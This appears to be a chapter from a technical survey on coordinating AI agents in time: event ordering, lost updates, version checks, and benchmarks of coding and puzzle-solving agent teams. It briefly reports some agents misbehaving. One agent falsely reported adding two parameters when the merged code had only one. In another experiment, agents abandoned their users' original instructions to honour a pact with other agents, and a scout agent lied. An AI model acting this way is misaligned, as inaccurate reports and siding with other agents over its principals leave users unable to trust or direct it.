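An agent can have a clear role and every resource it needs and still act at the wrong moment. Some tasks may need to happen in order. For example, a tester that starts before the last code change arrives will test an outdated version of the program. Other tasks require several agents to act at the same time, as when an app and its server switch to a new data format.

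### Which event came first

Agents on different computers can't always settle the order of two events by comparing clocks, because the clocks may disagree. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that doesn't need them. Event a "happened before" event b if any of these is true:

- The same agent did both, and did a first.
- Event a is the sending of a message, and b is its arrival.
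- Event a happened before some event c, and c happened before b.

Suppose three agents exchange three messages:

1. A chooses a data format and sends it to B.
2. B changes the code to match and asks C to test it.
3. Before B's request arrives, C sends A a note that the test server is slow.

A's choice happened before C's test, even though A never wrote to C, because a chain of events connects them through B. But no chain connects B's code change and C's note in either direction, so neither could have influenced the other. Lamport calls such events concurrent. Either one might be earlier by clock time.

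Agents can track this order with counters. Each agent adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the number to any message it sends. An agent that receives a number higher than its own raises its counter to that number before adding one. In the example, A chooses the format at 1 and sends it at 2. B receives it at 3, changes the code at 4 and sends its request at 5. C receives the request at 6 and tests at 7.

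If one event happened before another, it always has the lower number, but the reverse isn't true. C sent its note at 1 and B changed the code at 4, yet the two events are concurrent. If agents break ties by name, they can still put all events into one agreed order, which is enough to decide, for example, whose request for a file comes first.

### Why messages can't guarantee simultaneous action

Agreeing on an order is easier than acting at the same instant. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals camp on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

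General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. B receives it, but A doesn't know that, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm it, and so on.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no number of confirmations is enough. Suppose a protocol guaranteed a joint attack after some number of delivered messages. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost, so the message was unnecessary. The same argument removes each earlier message in turn. The generals would then attack without having communicated, which contradicts the assumption that they started with no plan.

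The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses prove that under any correct protocol, generals who attack must have common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that when messages may get lost, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them. So if a protocol guarantees that neither general attacks alone, neither will ever attack, even if every message arrives.

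Reliable delivery isn't enough either if messages can take arbitrarily long, or even if the delay is only slightly uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and has no timestamp. The sender must wait ε seconds to be sure that the receiver has the message. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, so the two never get through all the levels.

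### What practical systems accept instead

Real systems coordinate all the time because they settle for less than perfect simultaneity or complete certainty.

Agents can act within a short window of one another. If all messages arrive within ten seconds and the clocks agree closely, a lead agent can announce at noon that everyone will switch formats at 12:01. The agents' switch times will then differ by no more than their clocks do. Halpern and Moses define a weaker form of common knowledge for this kind of action, which a group can attain when message delays have a known limit.

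Another option is to accept a small risk. Suppose A sends ten messengers and attacks at dawn without waiting for a reply, and B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger fails independently with probability 10%, A attacks alone once in ten billion attempts. This estimate depends on the failures being independent. If a network failure blocks all ten messages, the extra copies don't help.

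Designers can often remove the need for agents to act at the same time. If the server accepts both the old and new data formats for a week, the app can switch at any time that week.

### Turns, waits and time limits

The simplest timing device is to take turns, although this leaves most of the agents idle.

A synchronisation point lets agents work in parallel, then holds them until a stated condition is true, for example that all four parts of a program are ready for a joint test. The faster agents have to wait for the slowest. If the four agents finish after 5, 6, 7 and 20 minutes, the first three wait a total of 42 minutes.

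Attaching a condition to a single step wastes less time. If the agent writing the manual needs only the menu design, it can start as soon as the design is finished, while the other agents keep working.

Any of these waits can last forever if an agent crashes, so each needs a time limit, as locks do. The limit is just as hard to choose, because an agent that takes over too soon duplicates the work of a teammate that is merely slow.

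### Two agents edit one plan

Agents can also work without waiting and check just before they write that nothing has changed. Suppose two agents share a launch plan. Agent A wants to move the launch from Friday to Thursday, and agent B wants to add a security review on Wednesday. Each reads the plan, thinks, and saves a complete new copy:

| Time | Event | Plan on file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A and B both read version 1 | Launch Friday |
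| 40 s | A saves its copy | Launch Thursday |
| 70 s | B saves its copy | Review Wednesday, launch Friday |

If agent B saves a copy that still has the old launch date, it overwrites agent A's change, which is called a lost update. Both agents report success, and neither made a mistake in its reasoning. In a small test in *S-Bus*, four agents wrote to one shared item while the software kept only the latest version. Updates disappeared without warning in all 20 trials.

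With a version check, each agent must state which version it started from. A's save is based on version 1, which is still current, so the software accepts it and saves the result as version 2. B's save is also based on version 1, so the software rejects it. B reads version 2, adds the review and saves version 3, which has the review on Wednesday and the launch on Thursday. The software has to check and save in one indivisible step, because otherwise both agents could pass the check before either had saved.

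As with locks, the check must cover the files an agent has read as well as the one it is changing, because its work may rely on them. STORM, a system presented in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), therefore accepts a write only if every file the agent has read is still at the version it read. If STORM rejects the write, it sends the agent the current text and a list of what changed.

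Liu and colleagues tested teams of a lead and up to four other agents on 16 Python libraries with the working code removed. The agents had to rewrite it so that the libraries' tests passed. The average pass rates were:

| Model | Single agent | Team with separate copies, merged later | Team with shared files and version checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
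| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

With all three models, teams using version checks did better than teams using separate copies, but a single agent did better than both with two of the models. If every test counts equally, which gives large libraries more weight, the teams with version checks came first with all three. The teams were allowed more model calls than the single agent, so comparing the two kinds of team is more informative than comparing either with the single agent.

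A check that runs only when an agent writes can't catch an agent that uses outdated information but writes nothing. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a support ticket and then revised it, while another read the first version and passed on a decision based on it. The second agent had saved nothing, so the software had nothing to check. This happened in 3 of 100 sessions. Locking the ticket before reading it would have prevented the problem, but other agents would have had to wait.

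### Why language models make timing harder

Ordinary programs often finish an operation in milliseconds, so they can simply retry after a conflict. A language model may reason for minutes, and *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) points out that it usually gets no new information during that time.

Lyu and colleagues measured the time lost in their case of the faulty service and its copy. When the software checked for conflicts only at the end, the second agent had to throw away about 32 seconds of work. When the agent got a notification as soon as the service changed, it needed only 6.4 seconds to notice the change and correct one setting. These are single runs, but they show the benefit of finding a conflict early and redoing as little as possible.

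Differences in speed make editing conflicts worse. Suppose one agent decides in 2 seconds and another in 20, and both keep editing the same file. The fast agent can change the file ten times while the slow one is thinking, so a version check may reject the slow agent's write every time. STORM deals with this by briefly reserving the file for an agent after rejecting its write.

In some tasks the environment changes even when no agent acts. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), which is about a single agent, notes that developers usually train models in environments that stand still while the model reasons. This suits most coding but not driving or fast games. *ROAR* (2026) tests several agents in multiplayer shooting games that advance at a fixed pace whether or not the agents have finished reasoning. If such a game advanced ten steps a second, an agent that reasoned for three seconds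 would act on a view 30 steps old.

### SyncPlan

One response is to plan rarely but write down what each step has to wait for. In *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one language model coordinates the agents by writing a list of steps for each of them in a single call. Simpler programs then carry out the steps, so the experiments don't test several language models coordinating with one another.

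Each step is either an action or a wait. An agent can wait until another agent has started or finished a particular step, or until an object reaches a stated condition. In Overcooked, for example, one cook could fetch a dish and wait until the soup is ready, while the other continues with the onions. Software checks these conditions directly, so nobody has to interpret an instruction like "serve when your teammate is done".

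The coordinator makes a new plan when agents are deadlocked or the current plan is stale. To detect deadlocks, the software follows the chain of waits whenever an agent starts to wait for another, and checks whether it leads back to the same agent. To detect stale plans, a small neural network estimates the probability that the plan needs correcting, based on the objects mentioned in the remaining steps, their current state and how they have changed over the last three frames. If the probability is above 0.7, the coordinator plans again. In validation, the network detected 99% of stale plans, but about 27% of its alarms were false.

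You and colleagues tested two cooks in Overcooked on three kitchen layouts. In the disrupted games, a cook could drop an item, part of the soup's ingredients could scatter, or a cook could suddenly find itself elsewhere. The success rates were:

| Layout | SyncPlan, trained | SyncPlan, untrained | Best other language-model method | Best reinforcement-learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination, no disruptions | 96.1% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
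| Coordination, disrupted | 93.0% | 88.4% | 71.5% | 88.7% |
| Ring, disrupted | 88.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% | 96.2% |
| Symmetric, disrupted | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

The trained version of SyncPlan has an advantage over the other language-model methods because its coordinator was trained on examples of the game and then by reinforcement learning in it. Without that training, SyncPlan was clearly ahead only on the disrupted Coordination layout. Agents trained purely by reinforcement learning beat it on Ring.

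SyncPlan's speed is more impressive. On the first layout it took 4.9 seconds, while the other language-model methods took between 13 minutes and 5.5 hours because they called the model repeatedly. You et al. state that SyncPlan needs less than 0.05% of the running time of these methods, but this is true only of the slowest ones. The reinforcement-learning agents needed about a second or less.

The second environment was Honor of Kings, a battle game between two teams of five, in which SyncPlan directed up to five characters to eliminate a chosen opponent. Untrained SyncPlan succeeded 72.1% of the time and the best alternative 68.7%, both using Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Training a smaller model raised SyncPlan's success rate to 86.3% and made it fast enough to keep up with the game, which the untrained version was not.

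You and colleagues then removed the network that detects stale plans. The success rate fell from 94.1% to 82.3% in disrupted Overcooked games and from 86.3% to 71.4% in Honor of Kings. In Overcooked games without disruptions, removing it made no difference. When the trained version instead replanned at short fixed intervals, it succeeded in only 23.5% of disrupted Overcooked games, because a new plan every few frames keeps interrupting half-finished steps.

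These results are good evidence that agents should replan only when something relevant has changed. But the network learned from the same three kinds of disruption that appeared in the Overcooked test, so it might be worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. You et al. also never tested SyncPlan without the wait conditions, so nobody knows how much of its success comes from them.

### Estimating how long to wait

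SyncPlan's software can detect when a condition becomes true. But an agent that starts a slow job on a server often has to check whether the job has finished, and checking too often wastes model calls. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single agent, working alone, can estimate how long such a job will take.

The agent ran three kinds of simulated server command, which took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. It chose how long to sleep before checking whether the command had finished. The score was

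N × exp((T_confirm − T_true) / T_true),

where N is the number of checks, T_true is when the command finished and T_confirm is when the agent found out. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. If a command finishes after 50 seconds, a single check at 60 seconds scores exp(0.2), or about 1.22. Checking every 10 seconds finds out immediately but scores 5.

After each of 12 rounds, the agent learned how its attempt had gone. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them. GPT-5.1's timing was close from the start. Qwen3-next waited 60 seconds every time and still scored well.

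A fixed wait succeeded, which suggests the test was too easy to show much about estimating delays. The prompt also advised agents to start with a cautious wait and then reduce it, so some of the apparent learning may be instruction-following. Waiting for a teammate would be harder than waiting for a server, because the teammate's delay depends on its own decisions. The teammate might even be waiting for the agent that is waiting for it, in which case no wait would be long enough.

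### Thinking while the world changes

An agent could also keep watching while it thinks. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) split one agent into several routines that run at the same time on the same model. In the video game Doom, a slow routine decides on a course of action, such as turning towards an enemy, while a fast one picks the next move. The agent reacted much faster than one that stopped to reason before each move, while keeping the benefit of reasoning.

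In another test, the agent watched a stream of system logs for faults such as memory leaks. With one Qwen model, it got 19 of 34 cases right, compared with 21 for an agent that read each log to the end before answering. But it used fewer than half as many runs of the model, and on average it answered after seeing 55% of the log. A sequential agent that could also answer early got 16 right. With so few cases, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

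Yakushev and colleagues acknowledge that when the fast routine acts without waiting for the slower reasoning to finish, it may do something harmful before the slower reasoning can stop it.

All of these tests involve one agent in a changing world. Its routines can read each other's unfinished reasoning from the model's memory, so a change of plan reaches them almost at once. Separate agents usually can't do this, so they learn of a teammate's change of plan only from a message or from its effects on the shared work.

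## What messages fix and what they do not

A message to a teammate helps only if several things go right. Suppose agent A decides to rename a function, and agent B is about to write code that uses it. To avoid a clash:

1. A has to notice that B needs the new name.
2. A has to tell B before B writes its code.
3. B has to understand which function A means.
4. B has to believe A, even though B's own copy of the program still has the old name.
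5. B has to work out what the change means for its own code.
6. A has to rename the function as promised.

If each of the six steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, all six succeed only about 53% of the time. A's promise is a commitment, meaning that A states what it will do and others base their own actions on that statement.

### Two features in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two coding agents separate features to add to the same program. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and saw only its own feature description. The features were compatible, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions conflicted when merged, for example because both changed the same function.

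The agents could message each other at any time, and each message appeared automatically in the recipient's next prompt. At the end, software merged the two sets of changes, with a small language model repairing trivial conflicts. A pair succeeded if the merged program passed the tests for both features. The success rates were:

| Model | One agent adding both features | Two agents, no messages | Two agents with messages |
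|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 15% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 3% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues report an average loss of 30%, but their counts show a larger one. Across the five models, single agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs with messages completed 558, or 46% fewer. With the paper's adjustment for task difficulty, the loss is 41%.

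Messages made no significant difference to success, although agents spent up to 20% of their steps on them. They did reduce merge conflicts, but mostly trivial ones that the merging software could fix anyway, and the advantage disappeared once it had done so.

In one failed task, two agents agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do. Each had to add an option to the same function, which groups items in a list. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value, and the other reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. The first agent made the capitalisation option off by default. The second reported a version in which it was on, and neither noticed the difference.

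Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes:

- **Wrong expectations (42%):** one agent clearly described its work, but the other acted as if that work didn't exist.
- **Broken commitments (32%):** an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- **Poor communication (26%):** agents left out important information or didn't answer questions. One asked its partner "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got a reply.

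These percentages correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs, so a different sample could easily change the order. They also depend on the readers' judgement of what went wrong.

### Messages that arrive too late

All the models in CooperBench date from 2025, but a newer test with Claude Opus 4.8 found the same kind of gap. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents requests that might have come from different developers.

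In the complementary tasks, the two pieces of code have to fit together. They don't if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In the contradictory tasks, both agents need to change the same code in ways that clash. One agent might be asked to make a sort ignore capitalization, and the other to make it descending. A single line of code can do both, but the agents will produce a conflict if each rewrites that line separately.

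The experimenters tried three ways of merging the changes and counted a success if any of them worked. Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Second agent continues from the first one's code | 54% | 77% |
| Working at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Working at once, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
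| Messages through a shared file | 20% | 63% |
| Private inboxes and agreed checkpoints | 32% | 77% |
| Shared-file messages plus the other agent's full request | 56% | 83% |

Opus 4.8 could usually write the code for each request. When each agent could run the tests for its own request, it passed them in 98% of contradictory tasks, but the merged program passed both sets of tests in only 38%.

In the contradictory tasks, 88% of conversations dealt with the code that both agents needed to change, and 59% reached a concrete agreement about it. But agents had to check for messages themselves, and mostly did so at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21–23% before making their first edit.

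Delivering messages automatically would solve the problem of unread messages, but it may not be enough. CooperBench did this, and its agents still gained nothing from messages.

Knowing the other agent's full request helped much more. In the contradictory tasks, 85% of conversations then named one agent as the owner of the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Agents may find it easier to name an owner in easier tasks, so this comparison doesn't prove that ownership caused the success. In 15% of conversations, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew. That can work for two small requests, but it loses the benefit of having two agents.

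### Promises that a partner can't check

In one CooperBench run, an agent promised to add two parameters to a function and later reported that it had added both. The merged program had only one. The other agent couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code, so it couldn't check the report before the merge.

A change can go missing even when the agent that made it kept its promise. In another run, one agent rewrote a whole section of code where its partner had added new functions. The merge reported no conflicts, but the new functions were gone. Mediratta and colleagues found that their agents often tried to keep an agreement and still failed. Some caused conflicts by making small extra changes, such as using a different style of quotation marks. In other pairs, each agent left the final merge to its partner.

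An agent can make its promises easier to check by pasting the exact first line of the new function instead of writing "I added the parameter". Its partner can then write code to match. The pasted line exposes disagreements about names and defaults, but it doesn't prove that the change is in the program. Khatua and colleagues saw successful pairs make similarly specific commitments, such as exact line ranges, although they did so rarely.

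*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes that coding agents declare what they intend to change, and that software enforce those declarations. An agent could update its declaration as the work develops, but it couldn't edit code that the declaration doesn't cover.

Agents do sometimes keep promises to their own disadvantage without such enforcement. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language. Some groups running the model Mythos 5 agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. The agents with slower versions then gave theirs up, as agreed. Keeping this promise meant abandoning their original instructions, so users won't always want agents to keep their commitments to each other.

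### Puzzles that each agent could solve alone

In coding tasks, it can be hard to separate poor coordination from poor programming. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, therefore used 32 puzzles chosen to be easy for one agent with all the information. They then gave two copies of a model different parts of each puzzle and let them exchange up to 50 messages. They define the tax as

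tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of two copies with one part each.

Scores run from 0 to 1. The single agent could also review its answer once, since the pair had many chances to correct theirs.

The experiment covered 11 models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5. The weakest lost roughly half of their single-agent score when they worked as a pair, and more capable models lost less. Every model lost the most on spatial puzzles, less on questions about relationships, and the least on puzzles with constraints to satisfy.

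In spatial puzzles, a correct message can mislead its reader. One agent might write "(2, 3)" for row 2, column 3, and the other might read it as column 2, row 3. One wrong step can then ruin the rest of the path.

Failed pairs tended to do four things: state facts that neither had seen, ask no specific questions, commit to an answer without combining both parts, and accept the partner's answer without recalculating it. Sun and colleagues added an instruction against each of these habits to the prompt, then removed the instructions one at a time:

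| Instructions in the prompt | Share of the tax recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 38% (±14) |
| Without "state only supported facts" | 28% (±15) |
| Without "ask your partner" | 18% (±13) |
| Without "combine both parts" | 36% (±14) |
| Without "recalculate the answer" | 10% (±13) |

Adding a few sentences to the prompt recovered a substantial part of the loss. The instruction to recalculate seems to have mattered most, although the margins of error overlap. Telling agents to combine both parts seems to have added almost nothing, even though not combining them was the best single predictor of the loss in the original conversations. Perhaps agents that recalculate an answer have to combine the information anyway.

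A strong agent can also do much to compensate for a weak partner. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.93, and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35. A mixed pair scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which model took which position, above the midpoint of 0.64.

GPT-5's score here is high, compared with 28% in CooperBench. Puzzles are simpler than programs, and the agents also had less to coordinate. They talked until they had one answer, and neither was changing a separate copy of anything while they talked.

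### Collecting facts without combining them

Even an agent that receives every message may get the answer wrong. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents. One easy task was to find the largest number in all the data, and one hard task was to sort all the data. Every agent had to submit the complete answer. The agents could communicate through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, depending on the experiment.

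Over 1,620 runs, the average success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next. The tasks were much easier for one agent with all the data. Given the amount of data meant for two agents, a single GPT-OSS agent succeeded in 97% of the easiest tasks and 80% of the hardest, while two agents sharing that amount succeeded in 82% and 41%.

The agents often found a sensible way to organise their messages. In the largest-number task, for example, almost all messages went to one agent, which collected the results. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but fail to combine what they learn. Their classification of failures gives a more mixed picture:

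- In 37% of the runs they classified, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough others. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100.
- In 30%, agents submitted different answers. In one run, 86 out of 100 agents agreed on an answer, while the others gave 11 different ones.
- In 29%, agents had all the data but calculated the answer incorrectly, for example as 619 instead of 620.

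These groups overlap, and only the last clearly shows agents failing to use information they already had. The most common problem was that agents stopped collecting information too soon, which software could prevent by refusing an answer until every agent has reported. Software couldn't fix the arithmetic errors as easily, unless the agents also handed the calculation to an ordinary program.

### Facts that only one agent knows

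An agent may have the decisive fact and still fail to convince the others. Psychologists study this with a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice. Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats. All four know the same three advantages of flat A, and each knows one different advantage of flat B, so each sees three points for A and one for B. If they pool their facts and count each advantage equally, B wins by four to three.

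A good test of this kind must be easy for agents that have all the facts and misleading for agents that have only some. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) suggests that agents should choose correctly at least 80% of the time when they have all the facts, and at most 20% when they know only their own part and haven't talked.

People find these tasks difficult too. Stasser and Titus introduced them in 1985. A later review of many such studies, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups spend much more time on facts they all know than on facts that only one member knows.

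Anthropic tested groups of four agents running the same model on hidden profiles, tasks in which the relevant facts are split among the members. The agents discussed a choice, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups gave the right option a majority in about 85% of episodes. The other models managed 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts came close to 100%. Four agents voting at random would give the right option at least three votes in 31% of episodes, so the other models' groups ranged from well below chance to slightly above it.

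The vote alone can't show where a discussion failed. An agent might never have mentioned its private fact, or might have mentioned it once and then given in when the others seemed to agree. Or the other agents might have heard the fact and given it too little weight.

Telling agents to trust each other more could cause a different problem. In another test, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody had warned the agent, but it could detect the lies by comparing the reports. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. No fixed level of trust works for both tests, because an agent needs to accept a surprising fact from an honest teammate and reject one from a liar.

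Coding agents face the same difficulty when they can't see each other's work. Khatua and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible with a stranger but makes it harder to work with a teammate on a separate copy of the code. They didn't test this explanation. Mediratta and colleagues found that giving an agent more information about a partner's work can make coordination worse. When the second agent in a hand-off could see the history of the first agent's edits, it overwrote that work in 30% of cases, compared with 15% when it couldn't. It often seemed to treat the edits as a failed attempt at its own task.

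### Lack of social skill or poor protocol?

Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents lack social intelligence, the ability to understand others, communicate with them and coordinate. If they are right, better models should do better under the same protocol, and training agents to work with others should help them on unfamiliar tasks.

Another explanation is that the agents are skilled enough but work under a poor protocol, where they can't see each other's work and can both edit the same code. If so, a better protocol should sharply improve the same model's results, and stronger models should still struggle without one.

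The hidden-profile results are the best evidence that skill matters. All the models had the same task and the same opportunity to talk, yet Mythos 5 did far better than the rest. The collaboration tax is also smaller for stronger models, which fits this explanation.

The coding results support the protocol explanation. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, Opus 4.8's success rate on contradictory tasks rose from 16% to 54% at almost the same cost. Across six combinations of open models and coding tools, the average success rate rose from 19% to 60%, the same as for a single agent. In the dining philosophers test, increasing the rounds of messages from one to three also eliminated Gemini's deadlocks.

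However, a hand-off works partly by removing the need to coordinate while working simultaneously, so it doesn't prove that the agents could coordinate that way. The agents that kept working simultaneously but received each other's requests provide better evidence. Their success rose to 56%, so not knowing what the other agent had to do caused much of the trouble. These agents were also told to solve both requests together, which may explain some of the gain.

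Messages usually replace only part of this shared knowledge. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of simulated robots, a central planner that combined all the robots' information succeeded 48.0% of the time. Separate agents succeeded 36.7% of the time without messages and 39.6% with them, so messages closed about a quarter of the gap with the central planner.

Other evidence makes a general lack of social skill a less likely explanation. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that coding agents coordinated with unfamiliar partners better than earlier methods did in a new version of Overcooked and in the card game Yokai, although specialised methods remained ahead on most measures in another card game, Hanabi.

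Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined 242 records of agents failing to work together and could turn only 39 into a clear question about what a teammate knew. This suggests that researchers shouldn't assume every coordination failure is a failure to understand a teammate. The proportion isn't an estimate of how often agents misread each other, because the criteria were strict and most of the records came from one software framework.

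Small improvements are weak evidence for either explanation. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two setups that should have performed alike and found a difference of 10 percentage points in one run of 100 tasks and none in the next. Seven of ten recently published gains from new coordination methods were small enough for such noise to produce. The gain from a hand-off is much too large to be noise, but the small gains from simply adding messages could be.

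Skill and protocol probably both matter, in proportions that vary by task. Software can assign the owner of a file, but it can't easily determine how much weight a group should give to a surprising fact from one member. A clearer test would be to give weak and strong models the same coding tasks, with and without enforced ownership. If ownership brought both close to single-agent performance, the protocol would be the main problem. If only the strong models benefited, skill would matter more. *Claim Plane* includes plans to test its enforced declarations on 30 pairs of CooperBench features, which would cover part of this comparison.

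## How trained agents learn roles and timing

Reinforcement-learning agents that train together can work out roles and conventions by trial and error, so nobody has to write these down in advance.

Learning from a shared reward is difficult, though. Each agent's teammates are learning too, so an action that worked earlier may now fail. The reward is also a single number for the whole team, so it doesn't show which agents earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

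### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses a small game to show how agents with a shared reward can learn the wrong actions. Agents A and B each pick one of three actions at the same time, and both get the payoff in the table. They play many rounds and don't know the payoffs in advance.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | Average for A |
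|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| a2 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| a3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Average for B | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The best joint action is a1 with b1, which pays 11. In the simplest version, each agent uses Q-learning and ignores its partner. It keeps an estimate Q for each of its own actions, and after receiving a payoff r it updates the estimate for the action it took:

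Q_new = Q + λ(r − Q)

The learning rate λ is between 0 and 1, so Q follows the average payoff of that action against whatever the partner has been doing. Each agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries the others, and it does this less often as training goes on.

At first both agents explore so much that their choices are nearly random. Against a random partner, a1 earns 11 a third of the time, −30 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is −6.3. Agent A comes to prefer a3, and B comes to prefer b3 for the same reason. If B's other two actions stay equally likely, A won't prefer a1 until B picks b1 about 65% of the time, but B has little reason to pick b1 while A avoids a1.

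While A keeps choosing a3, B then learns that b2 gives a reward of 6 instead of 5. Once B has switched to b2, A learns that a2 gives 7. Neither agent can now gain by changing its action alone, so they stay at a2 and b2 and never reach the reward of 11.

Even this climb depends on how much the agents explore. Action b2 has a payoff of 6 against a3 but −30 against a1. If A tries a1 and a2 equally often, b2 becomes B's better choice only when A explores less than 8% of the time. Agents that explore little enough to climb are also less likely to find the best joint action.

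Seeing the partner's actions helps surprisingly little. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that learned a separate value for every joint action, so they could learn that choosing a1 and b1 together earns a reward of 11. But they weighted these values by how often the partner had chosen each action, so they made much the same choices as agents that couldn't see the partner's actions.

One remedy is to make agents optimistic, so that each judges an action by the best payoff it could bring if the partner matched it. Action a1 then scores 11. In a game with two equally good joint actions, purely optimistic agents did badly because they couldn't settle on the same one. Agents that combined optimism with beliefs about their partner reached a best outcome every time. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) uses a similar idea with neural networks. Its agents scored 275 in a repeated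 climbing game, which is 11 in each of 25 rounds, while other methods scored 150 to 175.

Optimism can mislead agents when payoffs are partly random. An action that pays 20 one time in ten and −10 otherwise looks excellent to an agent that remembers only its best result. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early method that never lowers its estimate of an action's value. This method provably finds the best joint action if the environment is deterministic and has only one best joint action. Later methods lower their estimates slowly. *QSIM* (2026), which uses the climbing game as a test, reports that many algorithms still get stuck at the safer outcomes.

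### Who earned the reward?

Poor credit assignment can teach an agent to do nothing. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a two-player football team rewarded for goals. If one player becomes the better scorer, the team does worse when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. An agent can also be rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight, and wrongly attribute the reward to its own last action.

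A difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a default)

If a team delivers ten parcels but would have delivered seven had one robot stood still, that robot's difference reward is 3. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that calculating this reward usually requires an extra simulation for each agent, and that someone must choose a sensible default action, such as standing still.

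Their own method, COMA, trains a critic, which is a network that estimates the future reward Q(s, a) of a joint action a in state s. The critic then compares the agent's action with the average of everything that agent might have done, while the other agents' actions stay the same:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, a with aᵢ replaced by a′ᵢ)

The sum covers all of agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ, and πᵢ is the probability that the agent chooses each one. Suppose a robot can fetch a parcel, wait or block the door, with estimated team rewards of 10, 7 and 4 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 7.9, so the robot's credit is 2.1 for fetching and −3.9 for blocking the door.

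In small StarCraft battles, COMA did better than similar methods, and its best agents were competitive with controllers that could see the whole battlefield. Researchers still build on COMA. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026), for example, deals with actions such as steering angles, which have no short list of alternatives to average over.

These comparisons measure how much one agent's action changed the result, not its fair share of the reward. When a piano takes two robots to lift, removing either one makes the lift fail, so a difference reward gives each of them full credit. If two robots search the same room and either would have found the keys alone, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets credit.

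### Training together, acting apart

During training in a simulator, COMA's critic can use the true state and what every agent observes and does. After training, developers discard the critic, and each agent acts only on its own observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

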